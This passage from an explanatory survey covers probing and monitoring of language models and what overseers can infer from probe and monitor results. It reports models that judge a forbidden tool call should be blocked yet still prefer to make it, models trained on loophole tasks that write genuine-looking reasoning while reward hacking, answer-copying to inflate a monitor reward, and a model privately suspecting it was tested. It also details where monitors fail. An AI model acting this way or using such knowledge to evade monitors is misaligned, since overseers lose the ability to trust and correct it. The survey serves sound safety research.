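The two logits that decide the answer reveal almost nothing about the object's colour, but a few dozen logits, including some for words the model is unlikely to produce, reveal nearly as much as the activations. Information about the other objects is harder to recover and requires many more logits.

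The model may still have used colour. It may have compared the colour in the image with the one in the question and answered "yes" because they matched, whatever the colour was. A concept can therefore play a part in the computation and leave almost no trace in the answer. It can also be easy to read from the other logits without having influenced the answer.

### Safety judgements that do not govern actions

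Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, studied a case where the difference matters for safety. They gave three open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, simulated workplace scenarios in which a tool call was possible but against the rules. They asked each model either to judge the call by answering ALLOW or BLOCK, or to choose its next action. Gemma 3 27B judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred to make it in all 60 test scenarios. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35 and Qwen3-32B in 16.

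The researchers tested whether the model loses the safety information by the time it chooses an action, which would be one explanation. They trained a probe on activations from the judgement task and applied it, without retraining, to activations from the action task. On new kinds of scenarios, the probe's AUROC at the best layer was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. The information was clearly still there, although choosing the best layer makes these figures somewhat optimistic.

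They then looked for the direction in the activations that most strongly changed the judgement, and for the one that most strongly changed the action. When they pushed the activations equally far along each, the judgement direction changed the action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as the action direction did. This comparison favours the action direction, because they chose it for its effect on the action.

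A second experiment included a random push as a baseline. The model first gave its judgement, fixed as BLOCK, and then chose an action in the same text. The researchers pushed the activations towards BLOCK just before the judgement and measured the effect on both the judgement and the action. Positive numbers mean a shift towards the safe option.

| Model | Effect on the judgement | Effect on the later action | Effect of pushing along the action direction |
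|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.17 | 0.0009 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.73 | −0.0001 | 0.212 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6.03 | 0.0013 | 0.094 |

The first column uses a different scale, so only the last two can be compared with each other. In all three models, the effect on the later action was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random push of the same size.

The written judgement influenced the action more than the activations behind it did. Adding an external BLOCK message to the prompt strongly shifted all three models away from the forbidden action. In Mistral, replacing the activations at the judgement with those from a matching scenario under the opposite policy strongly changed the action only when the written label changed too. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats the written judgement as a new input when it chooses an action.

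The study leaves open whether the safety information that the probe read from the action task influences the action in some other way. The researchers pushed along directions that control the judgement, not along the direction the probe used. Removing the information from the action task's activations and measuring the action again would test this.

### Combining a reading with an intervention

A high probe score shows that the activations vary with the concept, but later layers may not use that variation. A successful intervention shows that a certain change in the activations affects the output, but that change might never occur on ordinary texts, or it might affect the output for reasons unrelated to the concept. If both results hold for the same directions, the activations normally vary with the concept along directions that influence the output. This is much stronger evidence that the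 model uses the concept than either result alone, provided that random changes of the same size have little effect and the intervention leaves information about other properties intact.

The probing and steering results have to concern the same part of the activations. If a probe reads a concept from one direction while a steering vector acts along another, the results provide little evidence about whether the model uses what the probe found. Guerner and colleagues' experiment on verb number comes close to the ideal, because the single direction that held half of the information also controlled the verb in most contexts.

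Even a strong joint result applies only to the layer, texts and task in the experiment. For example, a model might use the subject's grammatical number to choose a verb form but not use it when translating the same sentence. Real interventions also meet Harding's conditions only approximately, so Harding treats representation as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

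## What a reading can tell an overseer

Overseers may want to use probe readings to support claims such as "the model has this information", "the model lacks this information", "the model knows more than it says" or "our monitor will catch it". A reading clearly above zero supports the first claim fairly directly. The other three need more evidence than a figure in bits.

### "The model has this information"

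A positive reading is about the labels, which may fit more than one property. If two properties nearly always occur together, a probe trained to detect one may be detecting the other. For example, the model usually judges correct answers to be correct, so a probe trained to detect correctness may be detecting the model's judgment instead.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about maths and films. Lu recorded the activations at the end of each answer and then asked the model whether the answer was correct. One model calculated 14 × 14 as 197 and gave an 86% probability that this was right. The informative cases were wrong answers that the model judged correct and correct answers that it judged wrong.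 A probe for correctness should give the correct answers higher scores, while a probe that reads the model's own judgement should give the wrong answers higher scores.

Lu took the average difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers in one subject and used it to score answers in the other. In all eight comparisons, the scores followed the model's judgement rather than the truth. Lu kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and that it judged confidently, so the study does not show how often judgement and truth conflict. But a probe of this kind would fail when an overseer most needs it, on wrong answers that the model confidently endorses.

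### "The model lacks it"

A low reading shows only that a particular reader failed to find the concept with the data it had. How much this should change an overseer's mind depends on how likely that reader was to find the concept if the model represented it.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a layer holds a concept in a readable form, and the probe reports a concept in 5% of the cases where it is absent. If the probe finds 80% of the concepts that are there, a negative result lowers the probability from 50% to 17%. If it finds only 20% of them, the probability falls to 46%, so the overseer learns almost nothing from the negative result.

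An overseer can test how sensitive a reader is to simple signals by planting one and looking for it. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) either added a fixed random vector to the activations of Qwen3-14B or subtracted it. Their monitors could identify which they had done, though the text gave no clue. This shows that the monitors can read simple information from the activations, but they might still miss a concept that the model encodes in a more complicated way.

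Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* and found that common probing methods did not reliably find a direction for truth that carried over to other data. In some settings, these methods did worse than asking the model directly. An overseer who relied on such a probe might conclude that a model can't distinguish true statements from false ones when it would have answered correctly if asked. The models also had a separate internal signal for statements that were neither true nor false, which a probe with only two possible outputs cannot identify.

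The same reasoning applies to a monitor that raises no alarms. If it catches 90% of harmful requests and flags none of 1,000 requests, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.33% of requests are harmful. If it catches only 10%, that limit rises to 3%. An overseer who doesn't know what share the monitor catches can't infer any limit from the lack of alarms.

### "It knows more than it says"

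Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave this claim a definition that researchers can test. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers and use a scoring method to rank them. They measure the model's knowledge by the share of pairs ranked correctly:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

An external scoring method may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

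The study used three external methods: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method was a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and answer together. The researchers trained it on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. The test had about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, artists' record labels and books' authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing.

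One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B was most likely to answer "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of generating the answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. K measures only this ranking, so it doesn't reflect that the probe gave "Volvo" a probability of just 8%, which would be a log loss of 3.6 bits.

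Across Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%.

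A trained probe's ranking of answers may reflect knowledge in the model, but the study does not prove that it does. The probe can't have learned the test facts from its labels, because the researchers kept those facts out of its training data. It also can't score well by recognising easy questions, since it ranks answers to the same question. But it might be using surface differences between correct and incorrect answers. In the bus example, both correct answers contain a word from the question. The 40% figure comes from a comparison with the model's own probabilities, so it does not show how well a text-only classifier would have done. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but the researchers tried only three, none of which learned from labelled examples as the probe did.

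*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a reply to *Inside-Out*, argues that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. In its main test, models judged whether answers were valid. The difference between their logits for "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid answers with an AUROC of 0.887 to 0.980, without any training. A probe raised the AUROC by 0.076 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 0.008 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The models' stated answers were less accurate because the threshold for answering "YES" was in the wrong place. Shifting it by a constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81% for the smaller model and from 85% to 94% for the larger one.

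A misplaced dividing line can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because moving it does not change how the answers rank. A bigger problem is the reply's other finding, that when models wrote their own answers, a classifier using ten surface features of the answer transferred to new data at least as well as the probes did. The two studies used different tasks, so surface features may not have produced the 40% gap, but a claim of hidden knowledge still needs such a classifier as a baseline.

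Another way to test the claim is to check what the model saw in training. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. Its probes scored 84% on rare facts from that data, while the models answered only 54% of questions correctly. These scores measure different abilities, so the 30-point difference is not the share of facts that the models hide. A more useful comparison is with events after the models' release. The probe for the 7-billion-parameter model scored 80% to 83% on facts from the training data and 61% to 64% on later events, which suggests that much of its score depends on what the model learned. However, *LUMOS* excluded later events that any of the models could answer questions about correctly, which may exaggerate the difference.

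A model's unspoken beliefs are harder to check because there is no list of correct answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes thought it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods, and an overseer would do best to treat such a reading as a lead to investigate.

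### What the model's own activations add

A probe may predict a model's behaviour only because the text makes that behaviour predictable. In that case, another model's activations for the same text should work just as well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their probes used the activations for a question to predict whether a particular model would answer it correctly. Overall, probes on that model's own activations did about as well as probes on another model's.

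One reason is that the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In those cases, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and no advantage on maths questions.

This comparison puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. During training, the probe can learn that signs of the other model's success usually mean the first model will succeed too. On the selected questions, that inference is always wrong. The 5% may therefore overstate how much a model's activations reveal about its own success. The maths result is more convincing because the other models' probes kept up despite this disadvantage.

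Oldfield and colleagues kept the model the same and changed how it read the text. In their main task, a user described a conflict, asked whether the writer was in the wrong, and hinted at an answer. A monitor, which was a small trained add-on that could draw on the model's activations for the whole conversation, had to detect whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers trained some monitors on the original activations and others on activations from the model rereading an altered conversation. The table shows their AUROC.

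| What the monitor read | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded conversation | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Same words in a different format | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations did best in every test, but they never beat the best alternative by more than 0.014. Theory predicts a small gap for a powerful reader, because the activations contain no information that the complete text lacks. The advantage was often larger on conversations where rewording changed whether the hint affected the answer. On these tasks, an overseer who can't access the original activations would usually lose little by having the same model reread the conversation.

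### "Our monitor will catch it"

Monitors often look for rare concepts, and for these an average in bits is a poor guide to how useful the alarms will be. If a concept is present in 1% of cases, its entropy is only 0.081 bits, so even a perfect monitor can't provide more. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the cases that have the concept (its recall) and 1% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). Out of 10,000 cases, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 with the concept and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 without it, so only 90 of its 189 alarms, or 48%, are correct.

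To calculate the information in the alarm, we need the uncertainty that remains after seeing whether it went off. After an alarm, the probability of the concept is 48%, which leaves 0.998 bits. After silence it is 0.1%, which leaves 0.012 bits. Alarms make up 1.89% of cases, so the average is

0.0189 × 0.998 + 0.9811 × 0.012 ≈ 0.030 bits

The alarm therefore provides 0.081 − 0.030 ≈ 0.051 bits, or 63% of the maximum. A very different alarm can provide the same amount:

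| Alarm | Cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false positives | 90 | 99 | 48% | 0.051 bits |
| 69% recall, no false positives | 69 | 0 | 100% | 0.051 bits |
| Never goes off | 0 | 0 | none | 0 bits |

The first alarm would suit someone who can review every alert, and the second someone who wants to block requests automatically. An overseer can't tell them apart by the number of bits. Accuracy is even less helpful, since the first alarm is right in 98.9% of cases and the alarm that never goes off is right in 99%.

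The base rate (how common the concept is) also changes the result. If half of the test cases have the concept, the first alarm provides 0.72 bits and 99% of its alerts are right. If only one case in 10,000 has it, the alarm provides about 0.0006 bits and fewer than 1% of its alerts are right. A monitor's figure in bits therefore needs to be reported with the recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate.

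### From a score to an alarm

AUROC, the usual summary of a monitor's performance, does not depend on the base rate. But it averages over all alarm thresholds, including many that would cause far too many false alarms, while an operator has to choose one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds using one group of safe cases, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and then tested those thresholds on new cases.

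| Task | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot high-stakes requests | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% |
| Spot high-stakes requests | Text and activations | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% |
| Predict refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% |
| Predict refusals | Text and activations | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% |
| Predict that an agent will obey injected instructions | Activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% |

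In the first task, adding activations raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but increased the share of cases caught from 38% to 64%. A small gain in AUROC, like the one Oldfield and colleagues found, can therefore matter a great deal at a strict threshold. In the last task, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 cases. Gao also trained a monitor for the refusal task to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with false alarms limited to 10%, it caught more cases (81.1% instead of 77.8%) and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained for a 5% limit caught fewer cases than the original monitor.

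Even a good monitor needs enough safe cases to set its threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among n independent safe cases, the probability that more than 5% of future safe cases would exceed it is at most 0.95ⁿ. This bound falls below 5% only when n is at least 59. In a fourth task, with an agent using a web application, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases, too few to support even a 10% limit on false alarms. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading.

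False alarms also add up when a monitor checks the same task several times. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Keeping the rate at 5% for a task with ten checks would require a rate of about 0.5% per check. If the errors tend to occur together, the total is lower, so an operator needs to measure it on whole tasks.

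The agent tests show that a high AUROC is not enough evidence that a monitor will catch something. The tests had few cases and used activations from a single 7-billion-parameter model, so they are too limited to conclude that activation monitors generally fail.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this text instead of the activations. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask how much this can help. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the output and C a property of the output, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests. They prove that reading the reasoning as well as the prompt can raise the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most

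√( 2 I(C; Z | X) )

where I(C; Z | X) is the information in nats that the reasoning adds about the concept once the prompt is known. If this is 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points. The limit is loose for rare concepts. One that is present in 1% of cases has an entropy of 0.056 nats, which gives a limit of 33 points, although a monitor that always answers "no" is already right 99% of the time.

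It might seem that a monitor will work whenever the reasoning is informative about the output. Anwar and colleagues show that this is necessary but not sufficient, because the information splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(C; Z | X) + I(O; Z | C, X)

The second part concerns everything else about the output. For instance, the reasoning may reveal which variable names the code will use but not whether the code cheats.

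A real monitor also makes mistakes that the best possible one would not. It may fail to predict from the reasoning what the model will do (the information gap), or misjudge whether an output has the property (elicitation error). Using the model as its own monitor removes the information gap but not elicitation error. According to the paper, elicitation error probably causes most failures at present, because current models have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning.

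This analysis leaves out one possible advantage of monitoring. As the paper acknowledges, information may be easier to extract from the reasoning than from the output, a difference that V-information can measure but mutual information cannot.

Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on tasks with loopholes. On maths problems, for example, any negative number counted as correct. In two of the three main tasks, the models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the loophole, even though nothing in training penalised suspicious reasoning. Also rewarding the models for appearing honest to the monitor made the problem worse.

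They then added a reward based on an estimate of the mutual information between the reasoning and the output. This kept the monitor's accuracy high on the coding and maths tasks, but helped less clearly on a task of writing formal mathematical statements. The estimate compares 16 attempts at the same prompt, so, like InfoNCE, it can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Without the extra reward, the estimate rose and fell with the monitor's accuracy on the coding task (a correlation of 0.84) but hardly at all on the formal one (0.08), so it can't replace testing the monitor itself.

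A model could also raise the estimate by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, with prompts that explained what the reward measured. The share of reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55% with one prompt and to 26% with another. They conclude that current models do not seem to game the reward, since explicit attempts appeared in only about 1% of texts and the estimate changed little. The increase in copying is still a reason for caution when using the estimate as evidence that a model's reasoning is honest.

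### From the test to deployment

If only the base rate changes between testing and deployment, an overseer can correct a calibrated probe's probabilities. Suppose a probe trained on balanced data gives a request a 90% probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If 1% of real requests are harmful, the odds before any reading are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3%.

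No such simple correction exists when the texts themselves change. In Gao's test with injected instructions, thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as 18.7% less than 0.2% of the time, so the new cases probably differed from those used to set the thresholds.

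An average can also hide large differences between settings. At the 5% limit, all the cases Gao's monitors caught came from tasks using the messaging app Slack. The text-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 14.3% on those tasks, compared with 2.7% overall. An overseer who saw only the overall figures might think the monitor protected every tool equally well.

Readings from ordinary models may also not carry over to a model whose training rewarded it for evading the reader.

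Despite these limits, Anthropic considers internal monitors increasingly urgent because more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey lists improving and evaluating these monitors as urgent tasks alongside deploying them, which suggests that Anthropic does not yet consider them finished.
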